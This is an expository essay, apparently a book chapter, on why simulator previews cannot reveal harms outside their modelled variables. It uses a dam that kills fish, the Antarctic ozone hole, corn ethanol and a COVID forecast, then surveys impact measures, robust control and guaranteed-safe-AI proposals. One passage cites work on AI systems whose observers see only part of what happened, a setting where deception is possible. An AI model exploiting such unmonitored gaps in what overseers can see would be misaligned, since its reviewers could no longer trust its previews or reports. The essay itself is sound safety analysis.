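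Ghosh and colleagues state that this range does not cover completeness uncertainty, and that it covers the choice of model only to the extent that some parameters can stand in for different physical mechanisms. A companion paper by Mattie, Bixler and colleagues (2014) gives the same warning. The runs did surprise the team. In about half of them, contaminated water surged up from the pool that condenses the reactor's steam and onto the floor above. The program already contained the pool, the floor and the water, but the team had not expected them to combine in this way.

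### Facts that nobody listed

Some AI planners work with true-or-false facts instead of quantities. The planner's domain model lists the facts and, for each action, which facts must hold beforehand and which ones the action makes true or false. Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do (2011), in *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models*, observe that experts often cannot guarantee such a model is complete but can mark where they have doubts. An expert might note that an action possibly requires a certain fact to be true, or possibly changes one.

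The worked example has three facts and two actions. With labels from the dam, the facts are that the mains power is on, the irrigation canal holds water and the fields are wet. At the start only the canal has water, and the goal is wet fields. Opening the dam gate fills the canal and wets the fields, but it may need mains power. Starting the canal pump needs water in the canal. The pump may wet the fields and may also trip the mains.

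Each of these three doubts can be resolved in two ways, so there are 2³ = 8 complete models. The plan is to open the gate and then start the pump. In the four models where the gate needs no power, it opens and the fields get wet. In the other four the gate stays shut, and the plan succeeds only in the two where the pump wets the fields. The plan therefore succeeds in six of the eight models, and if all eight are equally likely, its robustness (the probability that it works) is 0.75. If the expert thinks there is a 90% chance that the gate needs power, the robustness falls to 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55.

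With K doubts there are 2ᴷ models, over a million when K is 20. Nguyen and colleagues offer ways to search for good plans without trying each model separately. But every model uses the same three facts. Possible preconditions and effects are by definition drawn from those facts, so no model contains the fact that the fish are alive.

Nguyen and colleagues assume that the real world matches one of the completed models. If silt has jammed the gate, that assumption is false and the figure of 0.55 is wrong. The figure is still right if the released water is cold and kills the fish, because that doesn't change how wet the fields get.

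The expert would need to list both the fish and the action's possible effect on them, because planners of this type assume that an action changes only the facts in its entry. If the expert lists "the fish are alive" but no possible effect on that fact, the fish survive in all eight models, and the planner reports a healthy river where it previously reported nothing.

### Omissions that feed back and omissions that do not

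Silt and fish are both missing from the reservoir simulator, but omitting them has quite different consequences for its predictions. Suppose the reservoir was built to hold 120, and the simulator sends anything above that over the spillway. Silt has since taken up 10 of that space, so the real reservoir is full at 110. During a wet spell, 25 flows in each day and the plan releases 15. Starting from 100, the preview shows volumes of 109.8 and 119.6 on the next two days, with a steady flow of 15 in the river. In the real reservoir, 9.6 goes over the spillway on the second day, and the flow below the dam is 24.6. Anyone who compares the preview with the river gauge will see that something is wrong.

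This is feedback, in which an unrepresented variable affects a represented one, and it makes the omission show up as prediction error. When the fish die, by contrast, water still flows in and out as before, so the predicted volumes and flows can be exact.

The difference can be put in symbols. Let x stand for everything the simulator tracks, z for a quantity it lacks and u for the plan. In the world,

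x(next) = F(x, u, z)

z(next) = G(x, u, z)

and the simulator has only

x(next) = f(x, u)

If z is the amount of silt, F depends on z, and no f is right for every value of z. F does not depend on the number of fish, so if z is that number, f can match F exactly and will then predict x correctly over any number of days, whatever G is.

A simulator's accuracy on the outputs it represents is no evidence about omissions that do not feed back into those outputs. For example, two rivers below identical dams could have the same F and differ only in G, so that cold water kills the fish in one while a hardier species survives in the other. Their gauges would give the same readings. A reviewer who thought there was a 30% chance of a fish kill should still think so after learning that the simulator has predicted volume perfectly for ten years, because that record is equally likely in either river.

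Feedback from an omitted variable can take time to appear. Silt builds up over decades, and a ten-day preview in dry weather may never come near the point where it matters. Feedback can also come through people, as when anglers complain about the dead fish, the authorities limit releases from the lower outlet, and the planner's supply forecasts go wrong a few months later. Whether an omission feeds back therefore depends on the time period considered and on what counts as part of the system.

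Calibration can hide feedback for a while. Suppose 0.1 a day seeps into the ground while the water table is low, and the simulator does not include the water table. Engineers who fit e to data from a full reservoir will get 0.003 instead of 0.002, because the fit counts the seepage as evaporation. The daily forecasts will look good until a wet winter raises the water table and the seepage stops.

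### Where feedback fits among the properties of side effects

Saisubramanian and colleagues classify negative side effects by seven properties. The table applies them to the fish kill.

| Property | Possible values | The fish kill |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | mild to safety-critical | serious for the river, no danger to people |
| Reversibility | reversible or irreversible | reversible if fish from side streams can return |
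| Avoidability | avoidable or unavoidable | avoidable while the water reaches the upper outlet |
| Frequency | common or rare | common in summer releases, rare in winter |
| Stochasticity | deterministic or probabilistic | probabilistic, since some fish survive |
| Observability | full, partial or unobserved | unobserved unless someone monitors the river |
| Exclusivity | prevents the task or does not | does not, since the farms get their water |

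Exclusivity is the closest of these to the feedback distinction. Saisubramanian and colleagues say that side effects are relatively easy to identify when they prevent the task, but typically hard to identify at design time when they don't interfere with it. One of their examples of the first kind is from Boston, where self-driving cars programmed not to hit obstacles stopped for seagulls that would not move. The cars were visibly failing to drive, and engineers later added the knowledge that a car can edge forward and startle the birds.

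The two distinctions are related but not the same. If the goal is defined by represented variables, such as a flow of 15 for the farms, then a side effect that prevents the goal must change a represented variable, so it feeds back. Side effects without feedback therefore all belong to the group that is hard to identify. But some side effects in that group do feed back. For example, silt can push the flow above its predicted value while the farms still get everything they need.

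Observability is what the agent can detect while it acts, which is also separate from what the simulator contains. A thermometer downstream of a dam could record the cold water on the day of the release, even though no preview showed it.

### Bounding what a model leaves out

Control engineers have long dealt with omitted variables that feed back into the system they control. They design a controller, such as an autopilot, from a simplified model of the machine, and the real machine has movements and delays that the model lacks, called unmodelled dynamics. *Robust Online Control with Model Misspecification* (2021) explains that robust control aims to tolerate these dynamics as well as uncertain parameters. The engineer does not have to know what the omitted part is, but must assume a limit on how strongly it responds.

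*Classical Discrete-Time Adaptive Control Revisited* (2017) uses the small gain theorem, a common tool, to prove that a controller can tolerate unmodelled dynamics. Suppose an error of size 1 in the machine's output excites the unmodelled dynamics, which return a new error of at most 0.5. The next trip round the loop returns at most 0.25, then 0.125, so the total can never exceed 2. If each trip could multiply the error by 1.1, there would be no such limit.

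Newer results take the same form. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves that a system remains stable as long as the strength of the unmodelled term stays below a threshold. The paper adds that when the model is a neural network, a larger network may match the machine more closely, leaving less unmodelled, but can also lower the threshold.

*Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) contains the best-known warning in this field, a counterexample involving adaptive controllers, which adjust their own settings as they run. Theorists had recently proved that several such controllers were stable, but the proofs relied on an assumption about the machine's structure that almost any omitted fast response would violate. Rohrs and colleagues simulated a machine with a slow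 part, which takes about a second to respond, and a fast part, which takes about a fifteenth of a second. The controller was designed from a model that contained only the slow part. The fast part makes hardly any difference for slow commands, so the model was good by ordinary standards.

When the command oscillated about 2.6 times a second, the controller's settings grew until the system became unstable. A command that oscillated half as fast caused no trouble. But when the command was constant and a small disturbance oscillated at this slower rate, the output seemed to settle while one of the settings drifted, and the system eventually became unstable. Rohrs and colleagues concluded that any persistent disturbance, however small, would eventually make the system unstable. An omission can therefore affect the system through feedback while the output still looks normal for quite a while.

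The problem had a solution, at least for simple machines. One of the later solutions, from *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013), keeps the controller's settings within fixed limits. The paper proves that the system then stays bounded for any command and for a class of unmodelled dynamics that includes the one in the counterexample.

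Such guarantees are valuable, but they cover only the machine's behaviour as the engineer measures it. A gate controller might provably hold the river at a flow of 15 despite every unmodelled lag in the motors, but that would not make the water any warmer.

### Antarctic ozone

Ozone in the stratosphere absorbs ultraviolet light from the sun. In 1974 chemists found that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could release chlorine there and destroy it. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it on and is free to attack another:

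Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Over the next decade, researchers built simulators to predict how much ozone would be lost. Most were one-dimensional. They tracked dozens of reactions between gases at different heights but had no latitude, so a single column of air represented the whole world. *Model Predictions of Ozone Changes*, a chapter by Johnston, Kaufman and colleagues in the 1985 international ozone assessment, compared six such models. The models predicted that total ozone would fall by 5 to 9% if the two main CFCs were released at the 1980 rate until the atmosphere reached a balance, which would take more than a century. A year earlier, the National Research Council had predicted a loss of 2 to 4%, and predictions since 1974 had ranged from 3 to 20%.

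Johnston and colleagues attributed those swings largely to better laboratory measurements of reaction rates and to modellers adding reactions they had overlooked. They devoted a section to the possibility that more chemistry might be missing, but thought it reasonable to hope that "omission of critical steps is now less likely".

In May 1985, Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin reported in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* that Antarctica was losing large amounts of ozone every spring. They noted that the one-dimensional models, which described the air at 30° north, predicted only small changes for at least the next decade, and that people often accepted these results by default as global estimates. By 1984 the ozone layer over the Halley research station was about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades, according to UKRI's *The story behind the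 discovery of the ozone hole*. Solomon, Garcia and colleagues, in *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone*, also put the spring loss there at about 30%.

The explanation turned out to be clouds. Solomon (1999), in *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, describes how most chlorine in the stratosphere is normally locked up in two compounds, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which do not attack ozone. In the extreme cold of the polar winter, thin clouds form, and on the surfaces of their particles the two compounds react with each other:

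HCl + ClONO₂ → HNO₃ + Cl₂

Sunlight easily splits the Cl₂ into chlorine atoms, so the destruction begins when the sun returns in spring. By the time of Solomon's review, about half of the ozone above Antarctica was vanishing each September. The old gas chemistry still held at a height of 40 kilometres, where it causes most of the ozone loss. Measurements there showed a loss of about 10%, as the models had predicted.

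This case involved both model-form error and omission. The models included ozone and chlorine but not the cloud surfaces or the reactions on them. Those reactions destroy ozone, so without them the equation for ozone, the models' main output, was wrong. The one-dimensional models also had no separate figure for Antarctica. That gap was easier to see because some other models included latitude and predicted larger losses towards the poles.

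The feedback revealed the problem because people were measuring the quantity that the models predicted. A statistician could then have fitted a discrepancy term to the Antarctic readings. But the term would not have represented clouds, and it would have been a poor guide to what an unusually cold winter might do in the Arctic.

### Fuel from corn

Life-cycle studies of biofuels add up the greenhouse gases from every stage of making and using a fuel. Early studies of corn ethanol counted emissions from fertiliser, tractors, refineries and exhaust, and subtracted the carbon dioxide that corn absorbs as it grows. They generally left out the effects on other farms. When American corn is used for fuel, grain prices rise, and farmers elsewhere may plough up forest or grassland to replace the lost food, which releases carbon from the trees and soil.

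*Use of U.S. Croplands for Biofuels Increases Greenhouse Gases Through Emissions from Land-Use Change* (Searchinger, Heimlich and colleagues, 2008) added emissions from land-use change to an existing life-cycle model. Without them, estimated emissions were 92 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per megajoule for petrol and 74 for ethanol, a saving of 20%. Land-use change added 104 grams per megajoule when its emissions were spread over 30 years, which raised ethanol's total to 177, nearly twice the figure for petrol. At the original 20% saving, ethanol would take 167 years to offset the carbon released from the cleared land.

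Later estimates of the land-use term were mostly much lower. *Effects of US Maize Ethanol on Global Land Use and Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (Hertel, Golub and colleagues, 2010) used a more detailed model of world trade and got 27. This estimate is lower because higher prices reduce consumption and raise yields, and the leftovers from ethanol plants replace some animal feed. Adding the same 74 for everything else gives 101, still a little worse than petrol.

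Researchers still disagree. Scully, Norris and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon intensity of corn ethanol in the United States*, put the land-use term at about 4 and concluded that ethanol causes 46% less greenhouse gas than petrol. Lark, Hendricks and colleagues (2022), in *Environmental outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard*, studied how American farmland had actually changed under the law that requires biofuel, and concluded that ethanol probably causes at least 24% more. Critics replied that Lark and colleagues had overstated the carbon loss from newly ploughed land.

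The early studies left out a contributor to a total that the model does calculate, which is the type of omission the NRC has in mind. The omission affected the early total of 74, but it never showed up as prediction error because nobody can measure the worldwide emissions from a litre of ethanol. Feedback exposes an omission only if someone can measure the output it affects, so critics found this one by thinking about what farmers would do.

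Once models included land-use change, after 2008, the uncertainty shifted from a missing variable to equations and parameters, such as how strongly yields respond to prices and how much carbon a ploughed pasture loses. A model that omits a term implicitly sets it to zero with no error bar, so the earlier models had hidden the uncertainty shown by the range from 4 to 104.

### A lockdown forecast

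On 16 March 2020, a team at Imperial College London published its ninth report on the new coronavirus, *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020). Its simulator contained individual people, each with an age and a home, who met others in households, schools, workplaces and the wider community. Some caught the virus, and some of those went to hospital, needed intensive care or died.

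If nobody did anything, the simulator predicted about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. The best package of milder measures would halve the deaths but still leave peak demand for intensive care at eight times what hospitals could supply. The team also simulated stricter measures that switched on and off with the number of patients in intensive care. With all four of these measures and a low trigger, Britain would have about 8,700 deaths in two years. Ferguson and colleagues concluded that suppressing the epidemic was "the only viable strategy at the current time".

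Imperial College London's Report 9 on COVID-19 does not consider the ethical or economic implications of mitigation or suppression. It warns that suppression carries "enormous social and economic costs" which might themselves damage people's health. The simulator had no variable for income, schooling, loneliness or postponed operations.

It did report how long the restrictions would last, which was about as close as its variables could come to measuring those costs. With the low trigger, social distancing would be in force for 78% of the time. With a much higher trigger, the share fell to 71% and deaths rose to 39,000. A reader could work out that roughly seven weeks' less distancing over two years would mean about 30,000 more deaths in the simulation. The table did not include the effects of seven weeks of distancing on a country.

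The team quantified mostly parameter uncertainty. When they varied the number of people each case infects at the outset from 2.0 to 2.6, the projected British death toll without any measures ranged from 410,000 to 550,000. They did not estimate the social costs, so they gave no range for them.

The model omitted those costs, and the team knew this and said so. The omission had little effect on the simulated epidemic, so even a perfect forecast of deaths would have been no evidence about the harm from closed schools. "Viable" in the conclusion has to mean that hospitals could cope and far fewer people would die. Ministers had to use other information to judge whether those costs were acceptable.

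The forecasts of deaths had different problems. Ferguson and colleagues said that the figure of 510,000 did not include the extra deaths that occur when hospitals are overwhelmed. Leaving out this feedback makes the figure too low. They also thought it highly likely that people would change their behaviour without government orders, which would make the figure too high. This second problem is an error of model form rather than a missing variable, because the simulator did include contacts between people, but its rules for the run without measures kept people mixing as usual while deaths mounted.

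## Can a preview reveal an effect outside its variables?

Suppose two valleys have identical dams. Each reservoir holds 100 and receives 10 a day, and each planner proposes to release 15 a day through the lower outlet, which draws cold water. Silver perch live in the river below the northern dam, and the cold water kills fish there. Below the southern dam, the water runs to farms through a concrete channel where nothing lives, so the cold does no harm. Both reviewers see the same chart of volume and flow.

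The example illustrates a general argument with three premises:

1. The preview depends only on the simulated starting state, the plan and the parameters.
2. Many states of the world correspond to one simulated state.
3. Some of these states differ in whether the plan does harm.

It follows that no reading of the preview alone can separate the harmful cases from the harmless ones. Let w be the complete state of the world, s(w) the simulated state that engineers would enter for it, u the plan and θ the parameters. The simulator computes

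preview = S(s(w), u, θ)

If two worlds have the same s(w) and the engineers use the same θ for both, the previews are identical. Any rule that bases its verdict on the preview alone, whether it is an expert's judgement, a checklist or another AI system, then gives the same verdict for both worlds. That verdict is wrong in one of them, because the plan should be rejected in the north and approved in the south.

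Adding randomness does not let a preview reveal an effect outside its variables. A simulator that draws random inflows produces a spread of previews, but the spread is the same for both dams. Fresh measurements of the volume don't help either, because even if the engineers update a digital twin every minute, the readings can enter the calculation only through the state or the parameters.

The third premise is true of only some harms, such as the harm to the fish. It is false of the flooding of the farm track, which the preview reveals if its flow forecast is right. Adding water temperature to the simulator would let the preview distinguish cold releases from warm ones, but not a river with perch from an empty channel. Adding perch would let it distinguish those two, but would still leave out the children who swim further downstream. With each new variable, the argument stops applying to some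 harms but still applies to the rest.

### Proxies among the represented variables

By this argument, a preview cannot show with certainty that an effect outside its variables will occur, but a reviewer may only need a better estimate of how likely it is. Deep reservoirs tend to keep a cold layer at the bottom through the summer, while shallow ones tend to mix. A preview in which the volume stays high all summer is therefore a warning sign of a cold bottom layer, even though the simulator does not represent temperature. Volume is a proxy here, meaning a represented variable that is correlated with an unrepresented one.

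Suppose summer releases kill fish at 20 of 100 similar dams, and that the warning sign appears in 60% of the harmful cases and 10% of the harmless ones.

| | Fish die | Fish live | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign appears | 12 | 8 | 60% |
| No sign | 8 | 72 | 10% |

A preview without the sign lowers the reviewer's estimate of the chance of harm from 20% to 10%. The reviewer starts with odds of 1 to 4. The sign is absent in 40% of harmful cases and 90% of harmless ones, so the reviewer multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.9 and gets 1 to 9. If the sign appeared in 30% of both groups, the multiplier would be 1 and the estimate would stay at 20% whether or not the sign appeared.

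A preview can therefore sometimes carry information about an effect it does not represent. The argument's conclusion allows for this and is consistent with the numbers. Of the 80 dams without the sign, 8 still lose their fish, and the missing sign does not distinguish them from the other 72.

The simulator doesn't represent fish, so no number of runs can supply the figures of 60% and 10%. Someone has to visit the rivers and count. Even then, the correlation may fail at a new dam. Some operators pump air into the bottom of a reservoir to mix the layers, and at those reservoirs a high volume is poor evidence of cold water. In *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018) explicitly assume the same kind of correlation when they train a model to predict where a simulator's omissions will cause errors.

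A fitted parameter can also be a proxy for an omitted effect. In the earlier seepage example, an engineer who found that the fitted value of e was higher than at neighbouring reservoirs might suspect a leak. This works only if the omitted effect feeds back into the variables in the model.

If the sign appeared in every harmful case and in no harmless one, the preview would reveal whether the harm occurs. But then worlds with the same preview would never differ in harm, so the third premise would be false. Anyone could calculate the harm from the simulator's output, so it would count as represented, just as average temperature does in a simulator that tracks stored heat.

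Hidden differences can sometimes be worked out from how hidden cases connect to visible ones. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) studies the related problem of inferring what a person values from their choices when the person sees only part of what happened. In one worked example, a dangerous ambiguity remains even when the system correctly models what the person can see, while in another, a correct model removes the ambiguity. In the second, two histories look the same to the person, but other, distinguishable histories already determine the values of the states in one of them, which is enough to fix the value of both. At the dam, the survey of other rivers provides the connection. Without it, the reviewer could not estimate the 60% or the 10% from the previews.

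### What the reviewer already knows

Reviewers can combine a preview with their own knowledge. A reviewer in the north may know that deep water is cold, see that the plan uses the lower outlet, and remember that people fish below the dam. The reviewer could then predict a fish kill, even though the simulator models neither temperature nor fish.

The prediction is sound, but the preview contributed nothing to it. The plan specifies the outlet, so the reviewer could have objected before anyone ran the simulator.

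In other cases the preview contributes more. Suppose the plan uses the upper outlet, which is above the water once the volume drops below 60, so operators then have to switch to the lower one. With a release of 15 a day, the preview shows a volume of 63.8 on day 7 and 58.7 on day 8. A reviewer who knows the outlet's height can predict cold water from day 8. The preview prompts this discovery by providing the date, which few people would have guessed, but the reviewer alone infers from the volume that fish will die. A reviewer who didn't know the outlet's height would see only that the reservoir was emptying.

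With such knowledge, the northern reviewer can be right to reject the plan and the southern reviewer right to approve it. This is consistent with the argument, because their verdicts depend on what they know about the river below as well as on the preview. The dam's owner would improve those verdicts more by inviting a fisheries biologist to the review than by buying a more accurate evaporation model.

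The conclusion matters in practice even though almost everyone who reads a preview brings other knowledge to it, because software reviewers can bring very little. A rule that approves every plan within fixed limits, like the automatic check in the data-centre design described earlier, uses only the preview, so the argument applies to it in full.

### Plans that change little

A plan that changes little among the represented variables might be expected to change little elsewhere. Researchers have developed a version of this idea for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, the reward being a number that the designer attaches to outcomes. An impact measure is a formula for how much the agent has disturbed its surroundings, and the designer subtracts it from the reward:

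total reward = task reward − β × deviation from a baseline

The weight β sets how cautious the agent is. The baseline is the state used for comparison, often the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) connects penalizing change to the frame problem of early AI research. A designer has to specify what should change and also everything that should stay the same, and the second list has no obvious end. A general penalty on change is meant to replace that list.

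#### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure the deviation by how many options the agent has closed off:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the current state, s′ is the baseline state, and the sum runs over every x in S, the set of all states. R(s; x) is the reachability of x from s. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the agent can eventually get from s to x and 0 otherwise. Because of the maximum, losses of reachability add to the sum and gains do not change it.

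A very coarse dam simulator might have four states, in which the water is high or low and the gate is working or jammed shut. At first the water is high, the gate works and all four states are reachable. If the agent jams the gate, the water stays high for good and the other three states become unreachable, so the penalty is 3/4. If the agent lowers the water with the gate working, rain can refill the reservoir, so all four states stay reachable and the penalty is 0.

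Suppose the agent lowered the water with a cold release that killed the fish for good. The penalty is still 0, because the states in S don't record whether the fish are alive. If the designer adds a variable for this, S has eight states. The release makes the four with living fish unreachable, so the penalty rises to 4/8. The formula is sensitive to this harm only after the designer adds the variable.

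#### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, consider goals instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random, and penalises any action that changes how well the agent could pursue them:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

new reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

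Qᵢ(s, a) is the amount of the i-th auxiliary reward the agent could still collect after taking action a in state s, with later rewards counting for less. ∅ means doing nothing, and the scale is usually the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅). Suppose there are two auxiliary rewards, and doing nothing leaves 10 of the first and 6 of the second attainable. An action that leaves 9 and 6 has a penalty of 1 and a scale of 16. With λ at 0.67, the default in the experiments, it reduces the agent's reward by 0.04. An action that leaves 2 and 1 reduces it by 0.54, over half the reward of 1 that the agent gets for finishing a typical task.

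The hope is that an agent that preserves its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will also preserve what the designer cares about but forgot to mention. For example, breaking a machine interferes with every goal that needs it. The experiments gave this some support. In one, five random auxiliary functions were enough to stop the agent from pushing a crate into a corner where nobody could retrieve it.

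#### What the experiments hid from the agent

Both teams used gridworlds, small boards of squares on which an agent moves one step at a time. Krakovna and colleagues found that relative reachability avoided the undesirable behaviours they tested for, such as saving a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back on the belt to break, as long as they recalculated the baseline at every step. In the 2019 experiments, a version of attainable utility preservation that could plan ahead passed on all five boards, while an earlier form of relative reachability failed on two.

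In each test, the agent had to avoid a side effect that the designers had left out of its reward. They recorded the damage on a separate score that the agent never saw. But the crate, the vase and the people on the board were all part of the state, and the agents could see them.

The same is true of a much larger test. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used SafeLife, a game in which patterns of coloured cells grow and die by simple rules. The agent earned reward for tasks such as creating grey cells or removing red ones. It earned nothing for sparing the fragile green cells, and the experimenters measured its side effects by how much it disturbed them. With a single auxiliary reward function, the agent caused between 28% and about 75% of the side effects of the same learning algorithm without a penalty, depending on the task. On the hardest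 of the four tasks, it caused 39% of the side effects and earned 11% more reward. These are good results for unrewarded effects, but the green cells appeared in the 25-by-25 window that the agent saw at every step. Turner and colleagues note that nobody had yet evaluated the method where the agent sees only part of the state.

An effect that is missing from the state altogether does not change the penalty under either measure. The reservoir simulator computes the same state whichever outlet the water leaves by. From the same state, the same future states are reachable and the same auxiliary rewards are attainable, so equal releases through the upper and lower outlets get the same penalty for any β or λ. If the plan for the upper outlet also released slightly more water, it could get the larger penalty, and the measure would then favour the lower outlet, even though that plan kills the fish.

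The definition of attainable utility has a loophole, because it lets an auxiliary reward depend on the action as well as the state. A designer could add a reward that falls whenever the agent opens the lower outlet, but only a designer who already suspected that outlet would add it. The experiments used random reward functions that depended only on the state.

#### Small changes in the mailbox

Sending an email with office software is a clear example of an action that changes the represented variables only slightly but has a large effect outside them. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, built a simulated office in which a language model manages a calendar, a task list and a mailbox. When the model sends an email, the mailbox only gains a message, but people outside the mailbox have read it. If the software lets the user delete the sent copy, every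 earlier state of the mailbox is still reachable, so relative reachability would give sending an email a penalty of zero.

Kovalenko and Redchych deal with this by labelling the tools by hand. They classify actions "by consequence, not by mechanism", so sending an email counts as destructive, as do deleting an event and paying for an order. An agent must propose a destructive action and wait for the user to confirm it. The labelling works because the people who did it know what happens to an email after it leaves the mailbox. After training, the agents asked for confirmation when using the office tools, but did so much less often in an online shop whose tools they had not seen, apparently because they had tied the habit to the tools' names. Showing them the labels helped only a little.

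#### Later work and open problems

Since the first experiments, most researchers have assumed that the agent is uncertain about the designer's wishes rather than about the state of the world. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022), Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli formally define the problem as one in which the agent is uncertain about its true objective and learns it later. Saisubramanian and colleagues, whose survey supplied the seven properties of side effects, list relative reachability as a method for effects that the agent can observe. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, judges that impact measures are limited to fairly simple settings such as gridworlds, largely because they require observable states, and reports little research on settings where the agent sees only part of the state. Overman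 and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the auxiliary rewards with scores from any set of overseers and adjust the penalty's weight after each action according to the observed loss, so the adjustment would respond to an effect outside the preview's variables only if someone observed the resulting loss.

Osogami would ignore the state and limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. If experience shows that sequences of a given length carry very little risk, regulators could allow sequences one step longer. The proposal is aimed at catastrophes such as human extinction, where an agent's actions are much easier to record than the state of the world. In the fish example, the difficulty would be judging risk from experience, since a long record of lower-outlet releases looks safe if nobody has counted fish.

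Even with a complete state, impact measures would have problems at a dam. One is the choice of baseline, because doing nothing can be dangerous. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a car on a motorway, which will crash if the agent does nothing. At a dam in a flood, leaving the gates alone may be the most dangerous choice available. Another problem is the level of detail. In a chaotic environment, almost any action changes the fine details of the future, such as next month's weather, so a measure that counts every detail penalises everything and the agent stops acting. Earlier researchers suggested describing the state more coarsely. That reduces false alarms by leaving out variables, but one of those may be the river's temperature. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of the field, concludes that low impact is hard even to define.

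An impact measure is therefore another proxy. A low score makes hidden harm less likely where hidden harms tend to accompany large visible changes, and how much less likely depends on the setting. That tendency may well be common, but the gridworld and SafeLife experiments could not measure it because every side effect they recorded was in the state.

### A proof over a cautious world model

The most ambitious attempt to cover what a preview might miss is to prove that a plan is safe under every possibility a cautious model allows. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a family of such methods. It argues that tests alone cannot give high assurance, because testers may miss a serious fault.

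A guaranteed safe system has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world outside it. The term is broader here than in most work on AI agents and includes models that engineers write by hand. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, in terms of the world model. The verifier proves that the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it fails to. The definition also requires the world model to cover all future effects relevant to the specification and, if feasible, to over-approximate them conservatively. An over-approximation includes everything the real system might do, along with some things it would never do.

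#### How the proposal treats uncertainty

Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to handle both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. Bayesian uncertainty is doubt that can be expressed in probabilities, such as a 70% chance that one evaporation formula is right and a 30% chance that another is. Knightian uncertainty is doubt to which nobody can attach probabilities. For the Bayesian kind, they suggest learning a distribution over many world models from data. They also suggest making parts of the model nondeterministic, so that it gives a set of possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities, and the verifier has to check them all. They recommend this for human behaviour because they doubt that any model of people could be both accurate and understandable.

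They give a simple formula for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved that a plan meets the specification for n steps, then the plan will meet it in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 0.01, a ten-day plan at the dam would have at least a 90% chance of meeting its specification, and a sixty-day plan at least a 55% chance.

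The approach could do a lot to protect the fish once someone thinks to consider them. Suppose the engineers add the temperature of the released water to the model. They don't know how the layers in the reservoir behave, so they allow any temperature from 8 to 20°C for the lower outlet and from 18 to 24°C for the upper one. The specification requires at least 18°C, the lower end of the range in which all the young perch at Burrendong survived. The verifier passes the upper outlet and rejects the lower one, without anyone having to collect weather data or solve a heat equation.

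An over-approximation can cover some causes that nobody has thought of. If the model lets the volume fall by anything from 4 to 8 a day, the verifier can prove that a reservoir starting at 100 will hold at least 20 after ten days. This is true whether the water evaporates, leaks out or flows into a neighbour's illegal pipe, as long as the daily loss stays within those limits.

#### What the proof leaves open

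If neither the model nor the specification includes temperature or fish, the verifier can correctly prove that volume and flow stay within their limits at both dams, even though the fish in the north die. The formula for model error does not reveal this harm, because the model may be exactly right about volume and flow, in which case ε is 0 and the plan is certain to meet its specification.

A distribution over world models doesn't solve this on its own. Suppose it includes some models with perch below the dam and some without. Records of volume and flow can't distinguish between the two kinds, as with any omitted variable that doesn't affect the recorded ones. A 20% chance of harm to the perch therefore stays at 20%, and the verifier takes it into account only if the specification covers fish.

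Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a household robot as one example. Its specification covers tasks such as cleaning and carrying, and forbids harm to humans. The world model covers the layouts of homes, the tasks and the robot's constraints. The sketch is only a few lines long, and a real design would contain much more. But the sketch omits pets, so a verifier working from it could pass a robot that steps on a cat.

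The proposal allows broader specifications. At the far end of their scale for world models, the designers use no world model and require the specification to hold in every possible world. Those would include worlds with fish below the dam, and also worlds in which the fish die in warm water, so neither outlet would pass. The designers suggest this rigour for components like sensors, but weaker models for social phenomena. The highest level on their scale for specifications encodes everything that humans might want in every context, which would cover the fish, but nobody knows how to write such a specification.

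#### Is the world too complex to model?

Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. First, the model can include uncertainty about itself, so the guarantee weakens when the model is less reliable. Second, in many of the most worrying scenarios, an AI system carries out complicated plans with high reliability, which it could do only if sufficiently accurate models were possible. Third, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

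The first reply works for doubts about what the model contains. At the dam, these include doubts about the daily loss of water and, once someone has listed it, the temperature.

The second concerns an AI system that pursues a harmful outcome and needs to predict the world to reach it. A system can cause a side effect without being able to predict it. The planner at the dam can kill every perch in the river without a model of perch, so its success in supplying the farms is not evidence that anyone could have modelled the fish.

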